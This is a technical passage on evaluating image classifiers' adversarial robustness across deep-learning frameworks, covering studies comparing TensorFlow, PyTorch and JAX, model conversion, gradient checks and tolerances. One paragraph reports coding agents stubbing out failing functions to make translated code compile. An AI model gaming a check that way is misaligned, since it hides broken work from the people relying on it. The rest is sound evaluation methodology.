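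The models also differed in clean accuracy. In 2018, the most robust VGG-16 classified 82.6% of clean images correctly and the least robust 86.4%. In 2019, the most robust VGG-16 was again the least accurate, at 82.8%, while the other three scored between 84.7% and 86.5%. The networks had evidently learned somewhat different functions, and a difference in how far training had progressed could explain the robustness gap as well as the framework could. (The digit networks don't show this pattern, but their clean accuracies were nearly equal.)

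Eslami Abyane and Hemmati (2021), in *Robustness Analysis of Deep Learning Frameworks on Mobile Platforms*, compared TensorFlow with PyTorch on larger networks and 3,000 ImageNet images that all the models classified correctly. They tested three architectures and three attacks in each framework, which makes 18 configurations on a PC. On a phone they also tested 8-bit versions of the models, for a total of 36. TensorFlow's MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50 were more robust against FGSM and BIM, while PyTorch's were more robust against the Boundary Attack. For InceptionV3 the order was reversed under all three attacks. They concluded that neither framework was better overall, but they did not test whether the differences between the frameworks were statistically significant.

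The comparison used ready-made models downloaded from Keras and torchvision, and not all of them represent the framework that supplies them. For two of the three architectures, one of the models was trained in another framework. The ResNet-50 weights in Keras came from the network's inventors, who trained it in Caffe, and the InceptionV3 weights in torchvision came from Google's TensorFlow model.

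The budget in this study is also uncertain. The paper gives ε = 0.005 but no pixel scale, and the models standardise their inputs differently. If ε applied after standardisation, it would amount to about 0.3 of a step on the 0–255 pixel scale for the PyTorch models and 0.005 of a step for Keras's ResNet-50. Saving the altered images as 8-bit PNG files would normally have rounded such small changes away, yet FGSM fooled the Keras ResNet-50 on 74% of images. More likely, ε was a fraction of the full pixel range, or about 1.3 steps, so the budgets matched across the models.

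Moving the same weights from PC to phone changed the attacks' success rates very little, except for a 12.5% drop for the Boundary Attack on PyTorch's MobileNetV2. Because the phone versions provided no gradients, Eslami Abyane and Hemmati made the adversarial images on the PC and tested them on the phone. They tested the 8-bit models the same way, and the median success rate fell by 3.6 points for FGSM and 23.8 for the Boundary Attack. They recommended 8-bit conversion as a defence that takes few resources, but nobody had attacked the 8-bit models directly, so the fall shows only that the images transferred poorly.

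### Converted copies and their originals

Openja and colleagues kept the weights fixed by comparing trained models with their converted copies. On the Core ML copies, FGSM's success rate jumped only for models trained in Keras. For PyTorch models converted to Core ML, it stayed at 74.9% on LeNet-5 and 79.9% on ResNet-18. These results support the suspicion that the jump came from a fault in handling the images rather than from greater vulnerability.

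The paper also ranks the two training frameworks, but its text contradicts its charts. Openja and colleagues first say that Keras models are more vulnerable because attacks succeed on them more often. In their charts, however, FGSM succeeds on 32% to 46% of images for the original Keras classifiers and on 74% to 80% for the PyTorch ones. They later call the PyTorch models more robust because their average indicator is 0.09, against 0.99 for Keras. But their version of the indicator measures how much the attack success rate changes on conversion, so a model that fails on every image both before and after conversion would get a perfect score of zero.

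The charts give another reason to be cautious about small differences. FGSM succeeded on 31.7% of images for the original Keras LeNet-5 in the ONNX experiment and on 46.1% in the Core ML experiment, although conversion can't affect the original model. A different sample of 1,000 test images would be very unlikely to change the rate by 14 points, so some setting probably differed between the two experiments.

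| Study | Same weights in both frameworks | Same attack code | Models attacked per framework and architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues (2018) | no | yes, Foolbox | one |
| Guo and colleagues (2019) | no | not stated | one, the most accurate of five |
| Eslami Abyane and Hemmati | no | yes, Foolbox | one, ready-made |
| Openja and colleagues | yes, by conversion | attacked only the originals | ten |

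None of the four teams tested whether the differences exceeded the variation between training runs. Guo and colleagues repeated an attack ten times on one model, but this measures only the randomness of the attack, and FGSM is normally deterministic.

These comparisons are now mostly of historical interest because Theano, CNTK and MXNet are no longer actively developed, and there seem to be no newer replications. The closest recent work, *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training* (2026), examines whether a separate implementation of one specification learns the same way, but it covers language models and doesn't measure robustness.

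### Why separate training can't isolate the framework

When two teams train the same architecture in two frameworks and attack both models, the gap between the scores has at least four possible sources:

- the framework's arithmetic during training
- the framework's arithmetic during the attack
- differences in the recipe
- luck

Porting an attack or a trained model raises only the question of how arithmetic during the attack affects the result. Comparing models trained separately in each framework gives a single number that combines this effect with the other three.

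Training differs between frameworks even when researchers set the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. By default, PyTorch and Keras draw a layer's initial weights from different distributions. The same seed also produces different random numbers in each. Openja and colleagues used identical training settings, yet their ResNet-18 reached a clean accuracy of 86.0% in Keras and 81.7% in PyTorch. Their GRU text classifier reached 85.0% in Keras and 71.1% in PyTorch. Models whose accuracy differs this much on ordinary inputs are likely to differ in robustness too, whatever framework runs the attack.

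Random variation between training runs depends on the kind of training, and it is small for adversarial training. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports a standard deviation in robust accuracy of 0.18 points across five runs of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.15 points across five runs on a version of CIFAR-100 with unequal class sizes.

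The random seed may matter far more for ordinarily trained models like those in the framework comparisons. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the seed, stopping each at 99.4% clean accuracy. They ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within the budget, on 100 images per network. At ε = 0.007, the verifier proved robustness for an average of 54.3% of images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks, and the best and worst networks were up to 83 points apart.

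Ten networks with almost the same clean accuracy had very different certified robustness. Some may just have been harder to verify, since a verifier can run out of time on an image that is robust, and attack success rates may not vary as much. But a study that attacks one network per framework cannot measure such variation.

Training more models in each framework reduces the effect of random variation between runs. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.23 points, the difference between two single models has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points. With ten models per framework, the standard error of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.10 points. The researcher would then know fairly precisely how the two training programs compare, but not whether a difference comes from the frameworks themselves or from their default settings.

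### One recipe in JAX and PyTorch

Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) provide a better-documented case in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. They built their training program in JAX and checked it against two published CIFAR-10 models that other teams had trained in PyTorch. All scores are robust accuracies at ε = 8/255 under the same set of attacks.

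| Training method | JAX model | Published PyTorch model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 only | 52.91% | 53.38% | −0.47 |
| TRADES, with 500,000 extra images | 59.45% | 59.47% | −0.02 |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy. To measure how much results vary by chance, Gowal and colleagues trained a baseline network ten times in each data setting. The standard deviation was 0.23 points without the extra images and 0.25 with them. With that much variation, two models from the *same* program would differ by 0.47 points or more about one time in seven.

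The yardstick is rough because the ten runs without extra images used a smaller network than the 52.91% model, and those with extra images used plain adversarial training instead of TRADES. Gowal and colleagues also trained two copies of each of their other models, including both in the table, and kept the copy that did better on separate validation images. Two comparisons can't rule out a framework effect of half a point or even one point, but they make a large one unlikely. Gowal and colleagues did not rule out slight differences in preprocessing and initialisation.

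Rahul Rade later rewrote the program in PyTorch. In the instructions for *Adversarial Robustness* (imrahulr, 2021), Rade tells users to expect robust accuracy about 0.5% lower than in Gowal and colleagues' paper and attributes the gap to a different dataset. DeepMind did not release the 500,000 extra images it had selected and labeled with a classifier, so the PyTorch version uses an earlier published set.

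This explanation is plausible, because Gowal and colleagues had compared the two sets of images within JAX. Robust accuracy was 58.41% with the published images and 59.12% with their own, a difference of 0.71 points. A reader who saw only the two programs' scores might have concluded that JAX produces more robust models.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

An experiment that runs the same attack on the same weights in two frameworks should convert models in both directions, with some trained in PyTorch and converted to JAX, and others trained in JAX and converted to PyTorch:

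| Model trained in | Attacked in PyTorch | Attacked in JAX |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | original | converted copy |
| JAX | converted copy | original |

Each row uses the same weights, so differences in training recipe or randomness can't explain a gap within a row. If running the attack in JAX weakens it, robust accuracy will be higher in the JAX column for both rows. If conversion weakens the attack, for example by masking gradients, the converted copy will score higher in each row. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases if they convert models in only one direction. Training several seeds per row would show whether the result holds beyond a single set of weights.

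The copies also have to compute the same function as the originals; otherwise, attacking both would test two different classifiers. In 2018, Guo and colleagues converted models from Theano to TensorFlow and Torch and found identical predictions on the whole test set, but they attacked only the separately trained models. In 2019, a converted ResNet-20 had 74.35% clean accuracy in CNTK, down from 82.66% in TensorFlow. For one image, the two versions' outputs agreed to about six decimal places after the first activation layer, but by the last layer the score for one class was 5.76 in TensorFlow and 1.92 in CNTK. *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024), a survey, mentions a study in which up to 72% of labels differed between frameworks after conversion.

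The attack code also has to match, because Cinà and colleagues found gaps between implementations even within PyTorch. Foolbox can supply the same code for both frameworks. The researcher should save the preprocessed images and random starting points as arrays and load them in both frameworks, because the frameworks' random number generators would produce different starting points. Repeating the attack in one framework with several sets of starting points shows how many images change their result by chance.

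Using the same images for both frameworks also makes the comparison much more sensitive. Suppose the attack leaves 420 of 1,000 images correctly classified in PyTorch and 424 in JAX, with 12 images misclassified only in PyTorch and 8 only in JAX. The other 980 have the same result in both, so they don't affect the gap. The standard error of the four-image gap is about √(12 + 8), or 4.5 images, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With a separate random sample of images for each framework, the standard error would be about 22 images, and even a real difference of three percentage points could go undetected.

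Finally, the researcher should take the altered versions of the 12 images that the attack broke only in PyTorch and test them on the JAX copy, then test the 8 from JAX on the PyTorch copy. If the altered images fool both copies, the models agree on them and one search failed to find them. If they fool only the copy they were made on, the two copies still compute slightly different functions near the decision boundary.

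## Why evaluate a model in the framework it was trained in?

No published study seems to have run this two-way experiment, so the advice to attack a model in its training framework rests on an argument instead of a measurement:

1. A robustness score is a claim about one particular trained model.
2. A converted copy may compute a different function, or the same function with less useful gradients.
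3. If an attack on the copy fails, that difference may be the reason.
4. Attacking the original rules this reason out, so a failed attack on the original is better evidence of robustness.

The argument holds for a typical research model, but there are exceptions at every step.

### Which model does the score describe?

Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release the exact model they evaluated, "to the extent permitted by underlying frameworks". They also call source code the definitive reference for a defence, because a conference paper rarely has room for every detail.

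But it can be unclear which version of the code produced a published score. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes a dispute over a defence called Sabre. Its developers gave contradictory accounts of whether their experiments included discretisation, which rounds inputs to a coarse grid. They then released a fourth version, which they said matched the original experiments. On a CIFAR-10 model they had trained, this version's accuracy rose to 100% under the reference PGD attack, so the attack was apparently pushing images towards the correct class. With the step direction reversed, accuracy fell to 4%. Anyone porting Sabre would first have had to decide which version the published claim was about.

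Rebuilding a defence raises the same problem. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) had to reimplement BaRT, which applies random transformations to each image, because BaRT's inventors had not released their source code. One transformation, printed in an appendix, no longer ran with the installed version of a software library, so the researchers changed it and made its settings less random. They asked BaRT's inventors for advice and followed it as closely as they could, but their results still measure the robustness of their own version of BaRT.

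When a claim is about a training method rather than a single model, retraining in another framework is a fair test, because a good method should work there too. The results still need a label showing that the model was retrained. In the tables that accompany their AutoAttack code, Croce and Hein (2020) mark each model as publicly available, supplied by its authors or retrained. Only two of the 44 CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ norm are retrained. For one of them, the original paper reported 15.5% robust accuracy, but robust accuracy was 0.26% under AutoAttack, and part of that gap could come from the retraining.

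### How much does conversion change the score?

Rane found that well-checked conversions in single precision can preserve predictions exactly, but matching predictions don't guarantee matching gradients. Comparing robustness scores would be more informative, and the leaderboards contain something close to such a comparison.

Gowal and colleagues trained their networks in JAX. RobustBench offers these networks for download, but according to Croce and colleagues it accepts only PyTorch models, so its copies must be conversions. For four of the CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.01 to 0.06 percentage points higher than in the original paper, or one to six images in 10,000. The original evaluation also included another attack, which could explain such a small gap. For two CIFAR-100 networks, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 0.64 and 0.82 points lower than in the paper.

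AutoAttack probably ran on the PyTorch copies. If so, conversion made it miss hardly any adversarial examples in these six cases. The networks came from a well-resourced laboratory and use standard layers, so a less common architecture may not convert as cleanly.

### What does a failed attack show?

A mismatch between the converted copy and the original model matters only when an attack fails. Suppose the original classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an attack on the copy alters those 900 so that the original misclassifies 470 of them. The original's robust accuracy is then at most 43%, however faulty the conversion. The attack may have failed on the other 430 images because the model is robust on them, the attack is weak, or the conversion corrupted the gradient, and the evaluator doesn't know which.

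A calculation with invented percentages shows how much this extra explanation costs. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that a defence is as likely to be robust as not. The attack always fails on a robust defence, and it fails on a weak one 10% of the time. If it fails on the original model, the probability that the defence is robust rises from 50% to

$$\frac{1}{1+0.1}\approx 91\%$$

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that conversion masks the gradients. An attack on the converted model then fails on a weak defence in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of cases, so a failure raises the probability that the defence is strong only to 1/1.19, or 84%. If checks on the converted model reduce the chance of masking to 1%, that probability is 90%. Evaluating a converted model therefore weakens the evidence much less when someone has tested the conversion well.

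### Where the advice comes from

The February 2019 text of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* has no rule about the training framework, and other published guidance doesn't seem to have an explicit one either, although the steps of the argument for such a rule are easier to find in print. The idea appears more clearly in the design of attack libraries. *Advbox* (2020), for example, describes a library that computes predictions and gradients in each model's own framework, whether TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet or PaddlePaddle. The original Foolbox worked in a similar way.

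Carlini and colleagues remark that reimplementing defences took five times longer than attacking them. This gives only limited support for staying in one framework, because it concerns rebuilding whole defences, and converting a network whose weights are public should take much less work. It is a better argument for releasing models.

### The risk of rewriting the attack

If the attack doesn't exist in the training framework, someone has to rewrite it, and that can distort the results more than converting the model would. DeepSec's rewritten FGSM found only about half as many adversarial examples as Carlini found by converting the model and using an existing attack.

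A converted model is also easier to check than a rewritten attack. The converted model should give the same outputs as the original on any input, but nobody knows in advance how many images a rewritten attack should break. Carlini still considers clean-room reimplementations, which are written without reusing the existing code, extremely valuable for confirming reported results once someone has compared them with that code.

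Standard tools can also favour one framework. Croce and colleagues say they limited RobustBench's downloadable model collection to PyTorch "for simplicity of implementation". They note that bringing published models into one framework often takes a lot of time, because architectures vary slightly and many models normalise their inputs in their own way. Other tools can then use the converted models. *Testing attacks against RobustBench models*, a tutorial for the Python attack library SecML, needs only the library's PyTorch wrapper to load any of them. The RobustBench leaderboard requires a model's weights and a public paper, but its rules don't mention a framework.

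### Deployed models without gradients

Many deployed models run in software that can't compute gradients. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied models for TensorFlow Lite, which runs networks on phones. They searched 173,905 Android apps and extracted 244 models. Existing converters could turn only 16 of these into PyTorch models with working gradients. Their own tool, REOM, converted 226, and the other 18 failed because they used custom or outdated operations.

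REOM first converts the phone model to ONNX and then repairs the parts that block gradients. TFLite often stores a weight as an 8-bit integer $q$ with a zero point $q_0$ and a scale $s$. REOM calculates the ordinary weight once,

$$w=(q-q_0)\,s$$

and stores that instead. Where the phone model converts intermediate values to integers, REOM divides, adds and clips but leaves out the rounding. The copy therefore computes a slightly different function on purpose, because the rounding would have made the gradient zero. On nine classifiers, the copies' accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the originals'.

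Zhou and colleagues ran PGD on the PyTorch copies and tested the altered images on the phone models. For comparison, they attacked substitute models, which they made by finding similar public networks and training them further on the same kind of images. Success rates are shares of the images that the phone model had classified correctly:

| ℓ2 budget, ImageNet classifier | Attack on substitute | Attack on converted copy |
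|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.56% | 89.03% |
| 0.1 | 5.62% | 96.14% |
| 1.0 | 10.23% | 99.65% |

The paper's abstract compares 10.23% with 89.03%, but these figures come from different budgets. When both methods had a budget of 1.0, attacks through converted copies succeeded on at least 96% of images for each of the nine classifiers, while attacks through substitutes succeeded on 2% to 41%.

The results at the smallest budget look less reliable. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 0.01 spread over a typical ImageNet input moves each colour value by less than a hundredth of an 8-bit step. A targeted attack on one of the other classifiers also succeeded less often at 0.1 than at 0.01, which should not happen. But these doubts don't affect the main finding, because the altered images fooled the phone models themselves.

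These experiments also give a reason to evaluate a model outside the framework it was trained in. If users run an 8-bit conversion, that version is the model whose robustness matters. REOM's approach approximates the gradients that Eslami Abyane and Hemmati lacked for their 8-bit models. A developer also can't rely on the model staying secret, because an attacker can extract it from the app, and Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how a defence works.

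### Five ways to connect an attack and a model

| Option | Software computing the gradient | What may need writing | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native attack | training framework | the attack | a weaker search |
| Multi-framework library | training framework | nothing | missing attacks or unsuitable defaults |
| Bridge | training framework | an adapter | wrong pixel scale, axis order or output type |
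| Converted model | attack's framework | a copy of the model | changed outputs or masked gradients |
| Black-box attack | none | a wrapper that returns outputs | many queries, few successes |

A multi-framework library such as Foolbox Native is often the easiest choice if it includes the attack, but some of these libraries offer only a few attacks. Advbox, for instance, lists six, the newest being PGD from 2017.

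A bridge leaves both programs where they are and passes arrays between them. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD needs splits into two factors at the logits $z$:

$$\nabla_x L=\left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_z L$$

The attack's framework can compute $\nabla_z L$ from the logits, and the model's framework can then backpropagate it to the image. Alternatively, the adapter can compute the loss in the model's framework, but this requires a small port of the loss code, which must be checked separately.

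Croce and Hein supply adapters that let AutoAttack, a PyTorch program, attack TensorFlow models. They specify the channel order for each framework and require a TensorFlow model without a final softmax. Conversely, SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Computer Vision)* uses CleverHans attacks written in TensorFlow against a PyTorch network. Copying arrays between frameworks takes time, but the model's gradient still comes from the framework it was trained in.

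Black-box attacks avoid the gradient altogether, at a price. One approach estimates it by changing each colour value $x_i$ slightly up and down:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{L(x+he_i)-L(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is the size of the change and $e_i$ selects the colour value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one full estimate takes 6,144 queries, while a white-box attack needs one forward and one backward pass. If the model rounds its inputs and $h$ is smaller than the rounding step, most of the estimates are also zero. Other methods save queries by changing many values at once in random directions, or by using only the predicted class.

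Carlini and colleagues recommend black-box attacks mainly as a test for gradient masking, because they should nearly always do worse than gradient attacks. Croce and colleagues describe an exception, a 2020 defence whose published robust accuracy of 52.4% fell to 18.5% under AutoAttack. Square Attack, AutoAttack's black-box component, accounted for more than ten points of the drop. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts lowered robust accuracy to 7.4%. A black-box attack may be the only immediate option for models whose framework offers no gradients. Advbox uses black-box attacks on Caffe2, CNTK, MATLAB and Chainer models.

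### Do coding agents weaken the case?

Translating code has become much cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that AI agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Translating the 535,496 lines of Zig cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents a line. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, whose model did the translation, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. At that rate, porting a 1,000-line attack would cost about $300, so the expense of rewriting an attack is no longer a good reason to evaluate a model outside the framework it was trained in.

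A port is hard to check, even with a large test suite. Bun's test suite makes over a million checks, and Sumner could run it on both the Zig and Rust versions because it is written in a third language. Even so, 19 known regressions got through. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, an assertion in Zig always runs the code inside it, but the Rust version used an assertion that the compiler removes from release builds, which also removed a function call that the program needed. Layers that share a name in PyTorch and TensorFlow but have different defaults can cause the same kind of error.

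An attack has no comparable test suite unless a reference implementation provides one. Sumner also found that when the agents were asked to get the code to compile, they at first replaced failing functions with empty stubs. A stub in an attack could return the original image, and the program would then run normally and report a robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy.

There is less evidence on machine-learning research code. The closest case is probably the rewritten jailbreak attacks that Fang and colleagues corrected, where even the extra round of corrections did not close the gap. Agents make models easier to convert too, so an evaluator can now try both routes and compare them. Checking will then be a larger share of the work.

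### Which option to choose

| Situation | What to do |
|---|---|
| A trusted attack exists in the training framework | Run it on the original model. |
| A multi-framework library has the attack | Use it on the original model and set its options explicitly. |
| The attack exists only in another framework | Use a bridge. If that is impractical, convert the model and test the altered images on the original. |
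| A benchmark accepts only one framework | Convert the model for the benchmark, and attack the original as well. |
| Users run a converted version that provides gradients | Attack that version directly. |
| Users run a converted version without gradients | Attack a differentiable copy of it, test the images on the deployed version, and add a black-box attack. |
| The claim is about a training method | Train several models in each framework and attack each one where it was trained. |
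| Only the model's outputs are available | Use black-box attacks and label the score accordingly. |

If two of these routes give different scores for the same model, the lower score is the tighter bound, as long as the altered images stay within the budget and fool that model.

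## How do you check that a ported model computes the same outputs and gradients?

Several of the options above rely on a converted model, so the evaluator has to show that the copy matches the original. Comparing clean accuracy is a weak test. Two models can each classify 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and still disagree on 200 of them, if they have no errors in common.

Comparing the predicted labels image by image solves that problem but can still miss a fault. When Openja and colleagues converted LeNet-5 from Keras to Core ML, the copies gave every test image the same label as the originals, and clean accuracy stayed at 99.85%. But their outputs differed from the originals' by 0.014 on average, about two million times the difference for the ONNX copies. FGSM's success rate jumped on these Core ML copies, and comparing raw outputs would have given researchers a reason to look for a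 fault before running any attack.

### Testing one stage at a time

A useful order of tests adds one possible source of error at a time:

1. Preprocess the images once, save them as arrays and load the same arrays in both frameworks. If the port has its own preprocessing, compare its arrays with the saved ones separately.
2. Put both models in inference mode and compare the output of each layer, starting with the first. Transpose the axes first if the frameworks order them differently.
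3. Compare the logits, then the predicted label for each image, then clean accuracy.
4. Give both loss functions the same saved logits and compare the results.
5. Compare the gradient with respect to the image, first for the difference between two logits and then for the loss.

Step 2 matters because later layers can hide an earlier mistake. *MKEvolve* (2026), which tests AI-written GPU code, notes that later components may partly absorb the error from a faulty one. One wrong layer can also make every layer after it look wrong. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) stops errors from spreading between modules by overwriting every module's input with the same values in both programs. It was designed to find bugs in distributed training, but the method works equally well for a ported model.

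Splitting step 5 lets you check the network separately from the loss. If a model is very confident, rounding can erase part of the cross-entropy gradient even when the network's backward pass is correct. The gradient of the difference between two logits doesn't have this problem.

Ordinary test images are not enough. A copy that rounds its input to multiples of 1/255 matches the original on every 8-bit image, so the tests should also include images with random noise and some adversarial examples made on the original. In outline:

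```
x, y   = saved images and labels
inputs = [x, x + saved noise, saved adversarial images]

for precision in [64-bit, 32-bit]:
    for v in inputs:
        for each layer k, in order:
            compare(output of layer k in original, in port)
        z_o = original(v);  z_p = port(v)
        compare(z_o, z_p)
        count images where the top class differs
        compare(loss_original(z_o, y), loss_port(z_o, y))
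        r = strongest wrong class in z_o
        compare(gradient of z[r] - z[y] in original, in port)
        compare(gradient of loss in original, in port)
```

When a comparison fails, the evaluator should fix the cause before running the next one. The two frameworks don't have to run in the same program, because the original model can write all its results to files.

### Four measures of difference

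Let $a$ be an array from the original, such as the logits or a gradient, and $b$ the same array from the port, each with $n$ entries. Four measures are useful:

$$E_{\text{abs}}=\max_i|a_i-b_i| \qquad\qquad E_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert_2}{\lVert a\rVert_2}$$

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert_2\,\lVert b\rVert_2} \qquad\qquad S=\frac{\#\{i:\operatorname{sgn}a_i=\operatorname{sgn}b_i\}}{n}$$

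The first is the maximum absolute error, and the second is the relative error of the whole array, which Jiang and colleagues use. Dividing entry by entry gives a maximum relative error, but this becomes very large when an entry of $a$ is close to zero. For one Core ML conversion that changed no labels, Openja and colleagues report an average absolute error of 0.13 and an average relative error of 520,000.

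Cosine similarity compares the directions of two gradients, and sign agreement $S$ is the share of entries on which ℓ∞ PGD would step the same way. No single measure catches everything:

| What differs in the port's gradient | Relative error | Cosine | Sign agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 times too small | 99% | 1 | 100% |
| Opposite sign everywhere | 200% | −1 | 0% |
| 1% of signs flipped, entries of typical size | 20% | 0.98 | 99% |
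| 1% of signs flipped, entries a thousandth of typical size | 0.02% | almost 1 | 99% |
| Zero everywhere | 100% | undefined | almost 0% |

The first row shows the result if the port averages the loss over a batch of 128 and the original sums it. The middle row assumes that all entries are about the same size.

### Random numbers, deterministic modes and batch size

Before comparing two frameworks, the evaluator needs to know how much each varies on its own. The same seed gives different random numbers in different frameworks, so both have to load any noise from the same saved array. Seeds are still necessary within each framework, and one call may not set them all. TensorFlow's `set_random_seed` sets the Python, NumPy and TensorFlow seeds, but according to TensorFlow's *tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism*, some newer NumPy generators don't use the global seed and have to be seeded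 separately.

GPUs can also add numbers in a different order on each run. All three frameworks have settings that prevent this, usually at some cost in speed:

| Framework | Setting |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)` and `torch.backends.cudnn.benchmark = False` |
| TensorFlow | `tf.keras.utils.set_random_seed(1)` and `tf.config.experimental.enable_op_determinism()` |
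| JAX on a GPU | `--xla_gpu_exclude_nondeterministic_ops`, a compiler flag |

Gradients may need these settings even when predictions don't. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) lists three fast implementations of attention, the central operation in transformers, that are deterministic in the forward pass but not, by default, in the backward pass. A vision transformer could therefore produce identical logits on every run but slightly different gradients. In TensorFlow, softmax cross-entropy, the usual loss for PGD, is non-deterministic on GPUs by default.

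JAX compiles each program with XLA, which adds another source of variation. OpenXLA, the project that develops the compiler, explains that XLA times several versions of an operation and picks the fastest, so compiling the same model twice can give slightly different results. The flag in the table also turns off this timing.

Deterministic modes make one framework's results repeatable on the same hardware and software, but they don't ensure that two frameworks produce the same results. PyTorch doesn't guarantee identical results even between its own releases or between a CPU and a GPU.

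Results from Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, suggest that non-determinism has little effect on a short attack. They measured robustness in TensorFlow 2.0.0, which had only a reduced form of deterministic operation, and added a patch from Nvidia. They ran three of their experiments, one for each of three image classifiers, both with and without the patch, and the results were consistent. Each attack was five steps of targeted PGD with ε = 0.01. However, the paper gives no figures for the comparison, and small differences have little time to grow in five steps.

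Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) report larger effects in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*. They showed that the order of additions alone can change the predicted label of an input close to the decision boundary, sometimes in only one of a thousand identical runs. They estimate that ignoring this can overstate robustness by up to 4.6%. They studied a linear classifier and graph neural networks, which rely heavily on non-deterministic sums, so the figure may not apply to image classifiers.

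Batch size affects rounding too, because a GPU may split up its sums differently for a larger batch. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) warns that a result computed in a batch need not exactly equal the same result computed alone. Both models should therefore receive the same batches, including any smaller final batch. A further check is to run one image alone and again in a batch of 128. If the two results differ by more than rounding error, batch normalisation is probably still in training mode.

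### Setting a tolerance

Framework test functions usually accept $b$ as equal to $a$ if, for every entry,

$$|a_i-b_i|\le \text{atol}+\text{rtol}\times|a_i|$$

where atol and rtol are the absolute and relative tolerances. For 32-bit numbers, the `assert_close` function in PyTorch has defaults of 10⁻⁵ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, which allow a logit of 10 to differ by 0.000023. Rane's single-precision conversions had logit differences of up to 0.0045, almost 200 times as much, without changing a single prediction. The defaults are too strict for a deep network, where rounding errors build up from layer to layer.

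Guessing a looser tolerance is also risky. *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) compares hand-picked tolerances for single GPU operations with tolerances calculated from correct runs. The hand-picked ones were typically 100 to 200 times wider, enough to hide real bugs.

A better starting point is to run the original model about 20 times on the same inputs and record each layer's largest difference from the first run. *MKEvolve* sets its tolerance at the maximum error over 20 correct runs plus three standard deviations. Under that rule, if the largest logit difference in any run is 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the standard deviation is 4 × 10⁻⁶, the tolerance is 4.2 × 10⁻⁵.

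Repeated runs tend to underestimate how much a correct port's results can differ from the original's, though. In deterministic mode the runs don't vary at all, so a tolerance based on them would reject a correct port for adding the same numbers in a different order. Even without that mode, repeated GPU runs use only some of the possible orders. In one test by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, the spread over 1,000 identical runs was only about a third of the spread over all the orders they considered.

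Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by running the reference implementation twice, the second time with inputs randomly changed by about machine epsilon, the relative precision of the number format (roughly 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit). The difference between the two runs at each layer shows how strongly the network magnifies rounding errors. An evaluator can calculate both tolerances and use the larger.

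One tolerance won't suit all inputs. In *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), correct 16-bit versions of one normalisation layer's backward pass needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs, but 0.125 on inputs so close to zero that the layer magnified every rounding error. The tolerance may therefore need to be calibrated separately for noisy and adversarial images, and for each layer.

The reference can also be less accurate than the program being checked. In the same work, a correct program returned 0.00146484 for one entry of a gradient, close to the 64-bit value of 0.00146491. PyTorch's 16-bit reference gave 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, so the correct program would have failed a comparison with it.

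### Repeating the test in 64-bit precision

Sixty-four-bit numbers carry about 16 decimal digits, compared with about 7 in 32-bit. Switching both models to 64-bit should shrink rounding differences by a factor of roughly 500 million, but it won't shrink differences caused by a wrong padding rule or constant. For example, according to magpylib-jax's *Choosing precision (float32 vs float64)*, this JAX port of a magnetism library agrees with the original to about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit and about 10⁻¹⁵ in 64-bit.

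For example, using the wrong batch normalisation constant changes an activation by about 0.05% when the stored variance is 1. TF32 can round an input by about as much, so the mistake could be mistaken for rounding error. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same change would be billions of times larger than rounding error.

Converting saved 32-bit weights and images to 64-bit adds no error, because every 32-bit number has an exact 64-bit equivalent. A JAX program has to set `jax_enable_x64` at the start. The JAX page *Default dtypes and the X64 flag* explains that JAX otherwise cuts 64-bit values down to 32-bit, with only a warning. If the models still differ by around 10⁻⁸ in 64-bit, one of them may be storing a constant, such as a channel mean, in 32-bit.

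The 32-bit test is still necessary because the attack will normally run in 32-bit. On recent Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch by default uses TF32 for convolutions but not for matrix multiplication, while TensorFlow uses it for both, according to the documentation for `tf.config.experimental.enable_tensor_float_32_execution`. The same fully connected layer can therefore run at different precisions in the two frameworks on the same GPU. The evaluator should turn TF32 off in both for the comparison. JAX has a similar setting, `jax.default_matmul_precision`.

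### When gradient signs disagree

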